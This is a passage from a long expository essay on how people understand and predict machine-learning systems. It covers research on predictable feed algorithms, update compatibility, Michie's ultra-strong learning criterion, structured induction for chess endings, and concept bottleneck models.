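| Compact and aligned | first-person pronouns; odd digits; commas; mentions of time | just over 60% for mentions of time, about 60% or less for the rest |
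| Available and compact | caring; achievement; likes with random errors; factual presentation with random errors | just over 60% for likes with errors, about 60% or less for the rest |
| Aligned only | two mixtures that included grammatical features | about 60% or less |
| Available only | a mixture of conservative values; the ratio above with random errors | about 60% or less |
| Compact only | first-person pronouns with random errors; a vaguely defined link to winter | about 60% or less |
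| None | grammatical features with random errors; caring combined with commas | about 60% or less |

On average, people predicted 85% of choices correctly for the algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% for the others. The best result among the others was 61.6%. No single criterion or pair of criteria had a statistically significant effect, but the combination of all three did.

Computational complexity made much less difference. People predicted the writing-quality algorithm well, even though it used the large language model GPT-4o to rate each post. They did poorly with an algorithm that only counted first-person pronouns, because hardly anyone reading a political feed thinks of counting pronouns. The lamps in the packing shed had the same availability problem.

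One algorithm that was not compact subtracted twenty times the number of retweets from the number of likes, then divided the result by the number of views. Every post showed all three numbers, but the formula doesn't match any familiar idea. To make an algorithm that was not aligned, the researchers ranked posts by likes and then randomly swapped some of them, so that even a person with the right idea would make wrong predictions.

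Participants also described what they thought the algorithm was doing. Those whose description matched it completely predicted correctly 97.5% of the time, so people rarely had trouble applying a correct idea. Finding one was much harder, and only 133 people gave a description that matched fully or closely. Of these, 125 had seen an algorithm that met all three criteria. When the algorithm did not use likes, replies or other measures of engagement, 44% of participants still thought it did. After failed predictions, some people added more features to their explanation without saying how the features combined, which made the explanation hard to disprove but not very useful for prediction.

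### Are the three criteria necessary and sufficient?

Popowski and colleagues claim that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets all three criteria. The "if" half is nearly true by definition, because little can go wrong when a concept comes to mind, fits into one idea, and leads the person and the program to the same answers. The more informative result is that the researchers could classify algorithms in advance, and that their classification cleanly separated the algorithms that were easy to predict from those that were hard.

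The "only if" half is weaker, because people can predict well from the wrong idea. In the posts that participants compared, ranking by likes gave exactly the same order as ranking by replies, retweets or views. Ranking by writing quality agreed with ranking by lack of toxicity 85% of the time. About 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right even though their explanations had little or nothing to do with the algorithm. One of them put shorter posts first and scored 87% on the ratio of likes, retweets and views.

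In an earlier version of the experiment, people predicted an algorithm based on likes divided by views significantly better than chance, although the researchers had classed it as not compact. The researchers found that many participants had relied on other features that happened to correlate with the ratio, and a further study showed that choosing posts without those correlations lowered accuracy. They dropped the algorithm from the main experiment, partly because of the correlations and partly because it was doubtful that a ratio of two numbers fails to be compact. Their explanation of the result is plausible, but real feeds contain many such correlations, so an algorithm that fails a criterion may still be predictable in practice until the correlations change.

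Participants also spent only a few minutes with a feed, so the experiment cannot rule out that people would eventually learn to notice pronouns or a formula. Popowski and colleagues accept that a concept can become available with time and that experts have compact concepts which other people lack. The questions were easier than most real ones, since each compared a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. All the posts were political. None of the algorithms adapted to individual users, and few of them resembled those that platforms use. Popowski and colleagues add that predicting when a system will make an error may require more knowledge of its internals than predicting its usual behaviour.

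### When an update moves the errors

A user's accurate mental model of a system can become wrong when the system is updated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who uses a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will need to return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting its predictions for them.

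They tested this with a game in which online workers and an automated assistant judged whether objects were defective. The workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves, but they could learn when the assistant was wrong. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. A worker could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing.

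Suppose there are 100 objects and the assistant is wrong only about the 20 blue squares. A worker who has learned this accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns $3.20. The developer then raises the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 85%, and the worker, who doesn't know what has changed, keeps using the same rule.

| | Before the update | Update that only removes errors | Update that moves the errors |
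|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Where it is wrong | 20 blue squares | 15 of the blue squares | 15 objects that are not blue squares |
| Correct recommendations accepted | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Earnings | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |

In the last column, 65 correct recommendations earn $2.60 and 15 wrong ones cost $2.40, so the worker nets only $0.20 even though the assistant has improved. A worker who learned the new pattern perfectly could earn $3.40 after either update, so the shortfall comes from the time it takes to relearn.

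The experiment had the same general result. Workers judged 150 objects, and halfway through, an update raised the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did worse than they would have with the old assistant when the update introduced new errors, but better when it only removed errors. The penalty for mistakes was deliberately high, and a smaller one would have reduced the harm from the new errors.

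Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. In the example above, the update that moves the errors has a compatibility of 65/80, or 0.81. They trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new. Compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, even though every new version was better overall. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is probably a bigger change than most updates, so these figures may exaggerate the usual disruption.

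Ordinary training does not account for which cases the previous version got right, so the researchers added an extra penalty for errors on those cases. A moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users. One version improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 72% for one user but worsened it by about 21% for another.

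How well people predict a system also depends on the kind of errors it makes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how the simplicity and randomness of a system's errors affect people's mental models of it. Workers learned when to distrust a system more easily if its errors followed a simple rule without exceptions. A slightly less accurate system with errors of that kind could therefore be more useful to work with.

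### Must the person and the machine reason alike?

Michie and Johnston thought a machine should represent a problem in a form its user would recognise. Builders of expert systems debated whether to go further and copy human thought processes, a strategy Slatter calls "cognitive emulation". Slatter examined arguments on both sides, including conflicts between emulation and the builders' other aims.

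Paul Lehner and a colleague, Zirk, tested the assumption directly in 1987. *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems* (Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin, 1989), a report for the US Air Force, describes the experiment. A person and an expert system had to cooperate to solve problems because neither had all the data. The researchers varied whether the two used consistent problem-solving procedures and what the person knew about the system. Some participants received no description of how it reasoned, while others had a short lesson on inference networks, the linked rules it used to draw conclusions, with a diagram and a simple example.

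People with a good mental model of the system did better than those without one, whether or not the system's procedures matched their own. Among people with a good model, performance was better when the procedures differed, probably because two methods can make up for each other's weaknesses if the person knows what the machine's conclusions depend on.

The result is evidence against the view that a machine must think like its user, but users still need to understand the machine. Inference networks, unlike large neural networks, are simple enough to explain in a short lesson. The task was also simple, and the participants had no long-established methods of their own that could interfere.

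Tolcott and colleagues followed this up with a study of eight Air Force specialists who chose targets for air strikes. Each studied the recommendations of a simulated planning program and tried to identify the factors behind them. Four of the specialists received a one-page summary of the program's steps. They classified 111 factors correctly out of a possible 172, compared with 96 for the other four. Half of each group saw maps and simplified information, arranged the way specialists think about the task, and the other half saw tables of data closer to the program's own workings. The specialists with the tables classified 114 factors correctly, compared with 93 for those with the maps. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people.

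Nearly all the specialists made the same mistake of listing a factor that could never have affected the program's choices because of how it did its calculations. The researchers had not meant the factor to mislead them. Many specialists also worked out their own solution, often using different criteria from the program's, and then questioned the program's answer. They seem to have explained its choices partly by what they would have considered themselves.

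Ilievski and colleagues accept that people and machines can reason differently, and say that for effective teamwork it is enough for a system's output to fit human concepts. They also report that in many fields, human-AI teams still do worse than the best person or system working alone. Lehner and Zirk's participants may have avoided this problem because neither they nor the system could solve the task alone.

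## How can we test whether a person has understood what a machine learned?

Predicting what a system will do is one sign of understanding it. In 1988 Michie proposed a more demanding one, which was that a system should be able to teach people to do its task better themselves. He set out three criteria for machine learning, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, restate as follows:

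- Weak learning: the system's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- Strong learning: the system also states its hypotheses in symbols.
- Ultra-strong learning: the system also teaches its hypothesis to people, who then perform better than people who have studied only the data.

Baskar (2023) describes the second criterion as communicating what the system has learned in a form people can comprehend, and adds that Michie assumed this form would be symbolic. But symbolic forms are not always comprehensible. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie describes an 83-node decision tree that a program learned for a chess ending with a king and pawn against a king and rook. A person could read any one node, but Michie called the whole tree a theory "for Martians" and said it was useless to humans.

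The third criterion makes comprehension measurable, because it replaces the question of whether an explanation seems clear with a comparison of two test scores. Muggleton and colleagues liken this to a school reading test, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it. In their definition, a set of rules is as comprehensible as people are accurate when they study it briefly, put it away, and use it to classify new cases. The benefit of an explanation is then

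average score after studying the explanation − average score after studying only the examples

If the result is negative, the explanation did harm. The second term is essential because people usually improve with practice even without a machine's help.

According to Muggleton and colleagues, nobody had documented an attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion in the thirty years after Michie proposed it. Accuracy was much easier to measure, and by the 1990s it was the only criterion in the usual definitions of machine learning.

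### Learning rules from examples

Muggleton and colleagues used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. The program starts with background facts, examples that fit a concept and examples that don't. It looks for rules that, together with the facts, imply all the fitting examples and none of the others.

In the family tree they used, Jake is Alice's father and Alice is Ted's mother, while Matilda is John's mother and John is Harry's father. Suppose the program learns that Jake and Ted fit the concept, as do Matilda and Harry, but that Jake and Alice do not. It could then arrive at these two lines:

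grandparent(X, Y) if parent(X, Z) and parent(Z, Y)

parent(X, Y) if father(X, Y) or mother(X, Y)

The program Metagol fills in templates such as "P links X to Y if Q links X to Z and R links Z to Y". Putting "father" in place of both Q and R fails, because neither Jake and Ted nor Matilda and Harry are linked through two fathers. The template works if the program invents a relation that covers both fathers and mothers. The program gives this relation an arbitrary label, but a person who reads its definition will probably recognise it as "parent".

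### The first demonstration

Muggleton and colleagues tested 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom knew Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in. The concept was "grandparent", but the researchers disguised it as invented chemistry so that the students could not rely on what they knew about families.

One group of 22 students first saw only the examples. They tried to state the rule and then answered seven questions about new cases. Next they read the rules that Metagol had learned from the same examples, and answered seven equivalent questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task instead, and then read the rules.

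Only 13 of the 22 students tried to write down a rule, and only one got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7 with the examples alone and 5.24 after reading the rules. The group that went straight to the rules averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower than 5.24. These students had not practised on the questions, so practice can't explain why they scored so much higher than the first group did with the examples alone.

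Some of the improvement may have come from greater willingness to answer rather than better understanding. Five of the seven questions asked only whether a relation held, so a student who guessed would have got about 2.5 of them right. An average of 1.76 suggests that many students declined to guess or followed a wrong rule.

### A correct explanation that did harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) looked for cases in which learned rules make people worse at a task. They began with noughts and crosses, but three trials showed no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the explanations overwhelmed a group of middle-school pupils.

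They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. Each territory is marked with one or more resources. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. Each winning set corresponds to a line in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning as the first player. The researchers had given it the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. They turned the rules it learned into short texts with pictures of the board.

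The study recruited 90 people online and compared two groups of 29 whose scores at the start were neither very high nor very low. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine others, and then faced the first 15 again in rotated or mirrored form. During training, both groups were told which moves were right, but only one group saw the explanations.

| Moves needed to win | Rule that the program learned | Effect of the explanation |
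|---|---|---|
| One | Make a move that wins | No clear difference |
| Two | Make two pairs while the opponent has none | Better scores (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Make exactly one pair, so that the opponent's block leaves a position you can win in two moves | Worse scores (p = 0.005) |

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Making three comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, and a common correction is to multiply each p-value by three. The corrected p-value is 0.015 for the harm but 0.084 for the benefit, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A second trial with university students was inconclusive because its comparison included only two people who had learned without explanations.

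### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", which is similar to Michie's human window but more formal. An explanation has to satisfy two bounds to be helpful.

The first is on the size of the search space. They assume that people learn a rule by searching through possible rules, much as the program does. If there are *m* templates with up to *j* conditions each, and *p* known relations to put in the blanks, the number of possible rules with *n* clauses is

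(m × p^(1 + j))^n

MIPlain had four templates with up to two conditions and two basic relations, so each clause had 4 × 2³, or 32, possible forms. A rule with two clauses is therefore one of 1,024 possible rules, and a rule with four is one of about a million. The rule for winning in two moves has two clauses. The rule for winning in three has seven once everything it refers to is written out, so it is one of about 34 billion. The researchers estimated that the online participants could manage two clauses and the students four. They predict that an explanation beyond these limits will do harm.

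The second bound limits how much a person must keep in mind to carry out the rule, measured in symbols. A board counts as ten symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself, and working out a single move takes 34. An explanation can help only if following it takes fewer symbols than solving the problem with the fewest possible concepts. The rule for winning in one move fails this test because any player would look for a winning move anyway. Counting pairs saves a player from imagining the next few moves, so the rule for winning in two moves passes.

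Ai and colleagues think the explanation for three-move wins did harm, even though it contained nothing false, because people learned only part of it. Someone who remembers only "make exactly one pair" will choose moves that meet this condition but don't force a win, while someone who has no rule may try out the possibilities. When participants described their strategies in writing, nobody gave a good account of how to win in three moves, and very few mentioned more than two of the conditions. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that half-remembered rules caused the mistakes.

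The evidence for the first bound is partly circular, because the researchers used written answers from the same experiment to estimate how many clauses people could manage. Only one of the three rules exceeded the estimate, and that rule was also the hardest to apply.

The number of clauses may also be the wrong measure of how hard a definition is to learn. In an earlier experiment with 78 students, Muggleton and colleagues showed some of them an eight-clause definition of "great-grandparent" that used only "father" and "mother", and showed others a three-clause version that used the invented relation "parent". The shorter version raised scores only under the most difficult conditions, and even then only marginally (p = 0.09). Eight clauses that follow one obvious pattern may be easier to learn than three that don't. The students could also look at the rules while they answered, so they did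 not have to remember them.

### Teaching the parts first

If a rule is too long to learn at once, a teacher might start with one of its parts. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this by teaching people to put things in order. Participants saw pictures of fruit and could compare the weights of any two on a balance. In the merging task, they combined two rows already in order of weight. In the sorting task, they started with a jumbled row. An efficient method called merge sort can order the jumbled row by merging repeatedly.

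The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the results of 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. They divided them into four groups of about 20. Two groups learned merging before sorting, and the other two learned them in the reverse order. One group in each pair also saw explanations of merging based on rules that a version of Metagol had learned.

People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting in the final test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). Ai and colleagues attribute this to a smaller search. A learner who already knows how to merge needs three more clauses to define sorting, built from eight relations, which gives roughly 8³ = 512 possibilities. Without merging, the definition takes five clauses built from six relations, or roughly 6⁵ = 7,776 possibilities.

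As the researchers acknowledge, people may have remembered the latest material better, which would be a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. Every group took the sorting test last, so people who had learned merging first took it almost immediately after practising sorting, while the others had worked on merging in between.

The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task, but they may have changed how people worked. The researchers compared the order in which people weighed the fruit with the steps of standard sorting methods. In the group that learned merging first with explanations, the number of people who used something like quicksort, another efficient method, rose from 7 out of 20 in training to 13 in the test. Their quicksort-like answers scored higher than their other answers. In the group that learned merging first without explanations, the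 number using something like merge sort rose from 2 to 9, but those answers were no better than the rest. A test that counts only correct answers would miss these changes. But the researchers tried to match each person's steps to 24 procedures, so some matches may be accidental.

### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting studies, experts wrote the templates that turned logical rules into ordinary sentences. This takes a lot of work for each new subject, and language models could do it much faster. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether such explanations teach people anything.

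The task was to find a faulty connection in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose a test that splits the suspects into two equal groups, since either result then rules out half of them. The researchers scored each choice by the information it was expected to provide,

−s × log₂(s) − (1 − s) × log₂(1 − s)

where *s* is the share of suspects in the smaller group. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four scores 1, a split of two and six scores 0.81, and a split of one and seven scores 0.54. They rescaled the scores so that the best available test always earned 1.

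A logic program first learned the strategy from example circuits. Two language models that specialise in code then described the program in plain English, and a more general model combined their descriptions into an explanation. Three models scored the resulting explanations, and the researchers checked the top quarter by hand before choosing which to use. Some high-scoring explanations contained a serious error because they didn't account for the circuit's structure.

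The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed the results of 144. Of these, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also saw the language models' explanations, and 42 saw short explanations written by experts. Everyone then answered 15 questions. Five were about circuits, and the other ten tested whether people could apply the strategy to blocked water pipes and to finding a number in an ordered list.

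The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The explanations may still have helped. The groups were of moderate size, and the scoring may have hidden differences, since even a fairly poor split earns most of the marks.

The researchers also looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. In this group, people with the experts' explanations did better on circuits than people who had learned alone (p = 0.046) and people with the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so it is more a reason to run another trial than a firm finding.

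The models that acted as judges were poor at predicting what would help people learn. They preferred the generated explanations to the experts' templates from the earlier studies, including the one that had apparently helped people win the Island Game in two moves, and rated the templates less accessible and less educational. The generated explanations were well organised but wordy, while the templates concentrated on the main decision. These results apply to models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models may be better teachers, but an engineer will have to test people to find out, because another model's rating is weak evidence.

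### Who is learning, and for how long?

The ultra-strong criterion compares people who had a machine's help with people who had only the data, so the result depends on who those people are and how long they have. Michie describes a task in which people had to work out which arrangements of two kings and a rook break the rules of chess. Each example was a row of six numbers labelled "yes" or "no". People without special training found no meaningful pattern in several hours. Jane Mitchell, a professional data analyst who could use any statistical tools, produced a complete and correct rule after two days.

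A program that taught this rule would be ultra-strong for the first group but not for Mitchell. The same applies to the students in Osnabrück, whose session lasted about 20 minutes. Muggleton and colleagues showed only that the students could not find the rule in that time, so the students might have found it with a longer session.

### Applying a rule and grasping it

A person can follow a rule correctly without understanding it, as someone looking up moves in Thompson's table would. Muggleton and colleagues guard against this in their definition, which requires people to answer without looking at the rules again. But in their experiment with 78 students the rules stayed on the screen, and the chemistry experiment seems to have used the same format. The students also had training in Prolog, so they were used to carrying out rules of this kind. Their scores are good evidence that they could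 apply the rules, but weaker evidence that they had learned the concept.

Asking people to name what they have learned is a partial test of understanding. The 78 students read definitions of four family relations and tried to name each one. For "ancestor", the 32 students who gave the right name averaged 5.75 out of 7 on the questions, and the 39 who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. But for "great-grandparent", those who gave a wrong name averaged 5.78. They could evidently use the rule quite well without connecting it to a concept they had known since childhood.

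The criterion also treats the labels in the data as correct. A system that taught doctors the misleading rule about asthma and pneumonia would have passed Michie's test, because the doctors would have become better at predicting which patients in the hospital's records had died. A trial could guard against this by including cases where the rule fails and checking whether people notice. None of these trials did so, because the researchers chose tasks where the learned rules were right.

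### When there is no short rule

The problems about grandparents, a nine-square game and fruit on a balance all have short solutions, so researchers can use them in an experiment that lasts an hour or less. Many of the problems people use machine learning for may not have short solutions.

Michie gives two examples from outside the laboratory, though neither fully tests the ultra-strong criterion. In the first, a logic program used data on 55 drugs to produce 59 rules about which were more active. Researchers picked out the features that appeared most often and condensed them into seven rules, which were easier to understand and predicted about 85% of cases correctly, compared with about 67% for the programs alone. In the second, a program learned rules from the records of about 180 breast cancer patients and predicted with about 80% accuracy whether the disease would return within five years.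 Specialists were 40% accurate, and they liked the rules because they could read and check them. Michie does not report whether the specialists' predictions improved after they read the rules, as the criterion requires.

A system might also teach without stating a rule. Ai and colleagues did not restrict the form of the explanation in their 2025 study. Schut and colleagues taught chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero using only example positions.

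A rough rule may be enough to pass the test even when no short rule is exact, because people only have to do better than they would with the data alone. Nunn's four phases are far simpler than Thompson's table, and a player who learns them will probably win more often. But that player has learned a simplification of what the machine stores, and will still be surprised by positions where the two differ.

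## Can a machine be made to reason in human concepts from the start?

People can learn a machine's rule only if it comes in a form they can understand, so one remedy is to control that form while the machine is learning. Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh began working on this after a program learned a chess skill perfectly but produced a rule that no player could use.

### An accurate tree that nobody could read

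In 1978 Michie taught a class at Stanford and set a chess problem that seemed too complex for ordinary programming. Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor from Sydney, solved it with a learning program that became known as ID3. He then tried a harder version, in which White has a king and rook and Black has a king and knight. The program must recognise whether White has a move that guarantees either checkmate or the capture of the knight on the following turn. Michie (1985) reports in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* that chess masters can take half a minute over such a position and occasionally get it wrong.

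ID3 grows a decision tree as the tomato grower's program did, by repeatedly choosing the question that best separates the examples. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) illustrates such a tree with the decision whether to use an umbrella. The weather is wet, dry or blustery, and the person may or may not be sheltered and may or may not already be soaked, which makes twelve possible situations. An umbrella is worth using in only one of them, when it is wet and the person is neither sheltered nor soaked.

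ID3 compares questions by measuring how mixed each group of examples is, using the formula from the circuit-testing study in the previous section. Here *s* is the share of the group that belongs to one class, and the formula gives the group's uncertainty in bits, from 0 when all the examples agree to 1 when they are evenly split. For the twelve situations, *s* is 1/12 and the uncertainty is 0.41. Asking about the weather settles the eight dry and blustery situations and leaves four wet ones with an uncertainty of 0.81. Those four are a third of the total, so the average uncertainty falls to 0.27. Asking about shelter leaves six situations unsettled and an average uncertainty of 0.33. ID3 therefore tests the weather first, then shelter, and finally whether the person is soaked.

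When the collection of examples is large, ID3 starts from a small sample. It grows a tree, looks for examples that the tree gets wrong, adds some of them to the sample, throws the tree away and grows a new one. A hard problem may take about twenty rounds.

For the knight problem, Quinlan devised 49 measurements of a position. ID3 needed 715 examples and 34 seconds to produce a tree with 177 nodes, counting both questions and answers. The tree ran five times as fast as the best program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months. But it was "completely opaque" to a chess master who looked at it. Michie's colleagues had the same problem with trees for other chess endings, as did industrial partners with trees for finding faults in circuit boards.

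### Naming the parts first

Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett, both at Edinburgh, responded with a method they called structured induction. An expert first divides the problem into named parts, then subdivides any that are still too complicated. ID3 then learns a small tree for each part, starting with the simplest. Each finished tree becomes a question in the tree above it.

They began with the ending of king and pawn against king, in which White wins by getting the pawn safely to the far side of the board. Niblett divided it into five parts. One was whether the pawn can get there without its king's help, and another dealt with pawns on the edge of the board. ID3 learned a tree of 7 to 20 nodes for each part, plus a top tree of 13 nodes that combined them. Shapiro then tackled a harder ending, in which White's pawn is one step from promotion and Black has a rook. He knew of no written method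 for it, and the chess masters he consulted thought nobody could write one. The solution had nine trees, none of which used more than seven questions.

For comparison, Shapiro also gave ID3 the basic measurements for each ending without the division into parts. Both methods could produce trees that classified every position correctly.

| | Small trees for named parts | One large tree |
|---|---|---|
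| King and pawn against king: examples needed | 62 | 304 |
| King and pawn against king: average time per position | 19.1 milliseconds | 23.9 milliseconds |
| Pawn against rook: examples needed | 61 | 175 |
| Pawn against rook: running cost, with small trees as 100 | 100 | 84.5 |

The nine trees for the harder ending have 108 nodes in total, compared with 83 in the tree for the same pieces that Michie called a theory "for Martians". The readable solution was larger, but a reader could take it one part at a time, and each part had a name that a chess player would recognise. Van Emden and Vellino argued that human concepts make programs more efficient. The running times do not settle this, because the named parts saved time on average in the first ending and added time in the second.

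Shapiro judged the readability of the trees himself, so his ratings are weak evidence. His speed in repairing them is better evidence. The program could print each question and its answer. When Shapiro checked the harder solution against a complete table of 209,718 positions, he found 15 wrong answers and corrected them all in under two hours. Earlier errors of similar subtlety had taken about twenty times as long. But he had helped to build the trees, so a newcomer might have been much slower.

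Familiar names could also hide problems. The experts had supplied a question about checkmate, but ID3 left it out because other questions happened to give the right answer in those positions. The program classified some checkmates correctly for reasons that no player would give. In the simpler ending, the programmers kept altering the code behind individual questions to fix single errors, until some of it was hard to follow. A reader could follow the tree but had to trust that each question meant what its name suggested.

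The method also depended heavily on the people who divided up the problem. When Shapiro trained single trees on the 61 examples that had been enough to train the nine small trees, the single trees provided on average only 0.151 of the 0.959 bits of information needed to classify a position. He concluded that the experts' division of the problem accounted for about 84% of the solution's power.

Structured induction worked outside chess. Michie describes a program for forecasting severe thunderstorms, built from thirty small modules learned from about 140 examples, that compared favourably with the national forecasting centre on a number of test cases. But the method needs someone who can name the parts of a problem, and for some problems there may be no such person. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, asked thirteen grandmasters to divide a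 very long win in the ending of two bishops against a queen into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked for their comments to be kept private.

### Skills that experts cannot put into words

Engineers usually built expert systems by interviewing a specialist and writing down rules. Progress was slow, and Shapiro reports that one working rule per day counted as adequate. One estimate put a chess grandmaster's store of patterns at about 50,000. Writing one rule for each pattern at that rate would take about 137 years, although a pattern is not always equivalent to a rule.

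Michie thought the difficulty lay in the nature of expertise. His laboratory's tests suggested that the more complex a skill is, the less of it specialists can put into words, even though they are confident that they can state their rules. Specialists teach apprentices mostly through well-chosen examples, so he proposed teaching machines the same way. A program could then learn the skill from an expert's decisions and write it out more fully than the expert could. Michie called this superarticulacy and discussed it in a lecture published by the Royal Society, *Technology Lecture. The Superarticulacy Phenomenon in the Context of Software Manufacture* (1986).

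His favourite evidence came from a study of soybean diseases at the University of Illinois in the 1970s. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, worked with computer scientists to write rules for diagnosing 19 diseases. The rules were right for 83% of 376 new cases. A program that learned its own rules from 307 diagnosed cases got all but one of the 376 right. Jacobsen improved his rules to 93%, then gave up and adopted the machine's rules as his reference.

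Jacobsen's decision suggests that the rules were readable as well as accurate. It is less clear that they expressed what he already knew, because the training cases came with confirmed diagnoses, and the program may have learned something from them about the diseases that was not part of his skill. To find out, the researchers would have had to compare the rules with the diagnoses Jacobsen made when he examined the plants himself. Quinlan's tree also shows that a program can learn a skill without stating it in a way that helps anyone. The pawn-and-rook ending is a better example of superarticulacy because the result was a method that players could read but had not managed to write themselves, although people had supplied its main concepts.

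### The dispute over rule induction

In *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, Brian Bloomfield of the Open University doubted that learning from examples avoided the problem with interviews. He asked why experts who cannot explain their skill should be able to choose the right examples or know which measurements matter. He studied Expert-Ease, a commercial program based on ID3, and gave it the X and Y values of ten points on a graph, each labelled "yes" if it lay on the line X = Y.

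A person would soon see the rule, but Expert-Ease could only test whether X or Y was above some number. Each test divided the graph with a vertical or horizontal line, so the resulting tree cut the graph into rectangles marked "yes" or "no". The tree was correct for the ten points, but it classified a new point by the rectangle it fell in, which could give the wrong answer. To follow a diagonal line exactly, the tree would need a separate tiny rectangle for every point on it.

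Bloomfield was more concerned that an expert might find a learned rule plausible without ever having used it, when the rule could still be false. A rule learned from incomplete examples has no support comparable to the proof a mathematician can seek for a conjecture. He wanted experts to be able to back up the rules with stronger arguments, and to consider the consequences of errors before anyone used the method.

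Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, replied that experts' ability to supply good examples was an empirical finding, and cited the soybean study. On the graph, they pointed out that a rule can use only the language available for stating it, whether a person or a program writes it. If someone adds the question "Does X equal Y?", the program will find the simple rule. They also said that newer programs could detect irrelevant measurements, and that in practice the method had often been faster, cheaper and more accurate than interviews. They declared that Michie was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease.

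In *More comments on rule induction*, Bloomfield objected that they had answered only three of his seven concerns. He argued that an extra question might remove a contradiction between two examples, but an expert would still have to explain why the question was relevant, which was the slow work the method was supposed to avoid. An interviewer can also ask about causes, which a list of examples leaves out.

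Bratko and Michie had the better practical evidence, since their programs worked on real problems. But their answer about the graph supports Bloomfield's point that the crucial concept must come from outside the examples. Their answer about irrelevant measurements is also incomplete, because a program keeps any measurement that helps to separate the examples, and the yellow light in the tomato grower's photographs separated them perfectly. Likewise, the records of pneumonia patients could not show why those with asthma had survived.

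### Concept bottleneck models

Neural networks can learn from raw photographs, for which Shapiro's programmers would have had to write every basic measurement by hand. A concept bottleneck model combines this ability with a human list of concepts. It works in two stages,

c = g(x) and y = f(c)

where x is the input, c is a list of predicted concepts and y is the answer. The first stage, g, is a neural network trained on examples that people have labelled with the concepts as well as the answer. The second stage, f, sees only the concepts and is often a simple formula.

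Suppose the tomato grower chooses two concepts, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. "Coloured" means that the fruit has reached the final colour of its variety, and "green patch" means that some green remains near the stem. The second stage calculates

score = 3 × coloured − 2 × green patch − 2

and the answer is "ripe" if the score is above 0. In one photograph, the network detects both concepts, so the score is −1 and the answer is "unripe". The grower looks at the list and sees that the "green patch" is only the shadow of a leaf. Changing that concept to 0 raises the score to 1, and the answer becomes "ripe". The grower has corrected the program's reasoning without touching a single weight in the network.

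Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020 and tested them on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. Their best version identified about 80% of the birds, compared with about 82% for an ordinary network, but was slightly more accurate at grading the X-rays. Correcting some of the predicted concepts by hand made the answers more accurate.

### When the label is wrong

A concept bottleneck model is readable only if its labels are accurate, and they can be inaccurate in two ways. In the first, called concept leakage, a unit carries information beyond what its label describes. Networks usually predict a concept as a number between 0 and 1, and the second stage can use the exact number. If two species of bird both have brown wings, for example, the network might learn to output 0.95 for one and 0.75 for the other, because the difference helps the second stage tell them apart. Anyone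 reading the unit labelled "wing colour" would see "brown" both times, without knowing that the exact numbers also encoded, say, the shape of the beak. If a person then changed 0.75 to 1 because the wings are plainly brown, the model might switch to the wrong species.

Rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 before the second stage prevents this, but not the second kind of failure, in which the unit detects the wrong thing. In the grower's first eight photographs, every fully coloured tomato was under the yellow lamps. A network trained to detect "coloured" could learn to detect the lamps instead, and the model would then give a readable but wrong reason for its answer.

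Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, argue that ordinary concept bottleneck models give people no way to check whether the model's concepts match what people mean by them. Some earlier work, including a 2025 model by Jeon and colleagues, tied concepts to particular regions of a picture, but Colamonaco and colleagues wanted people to see what the model counts as an example of each concept.

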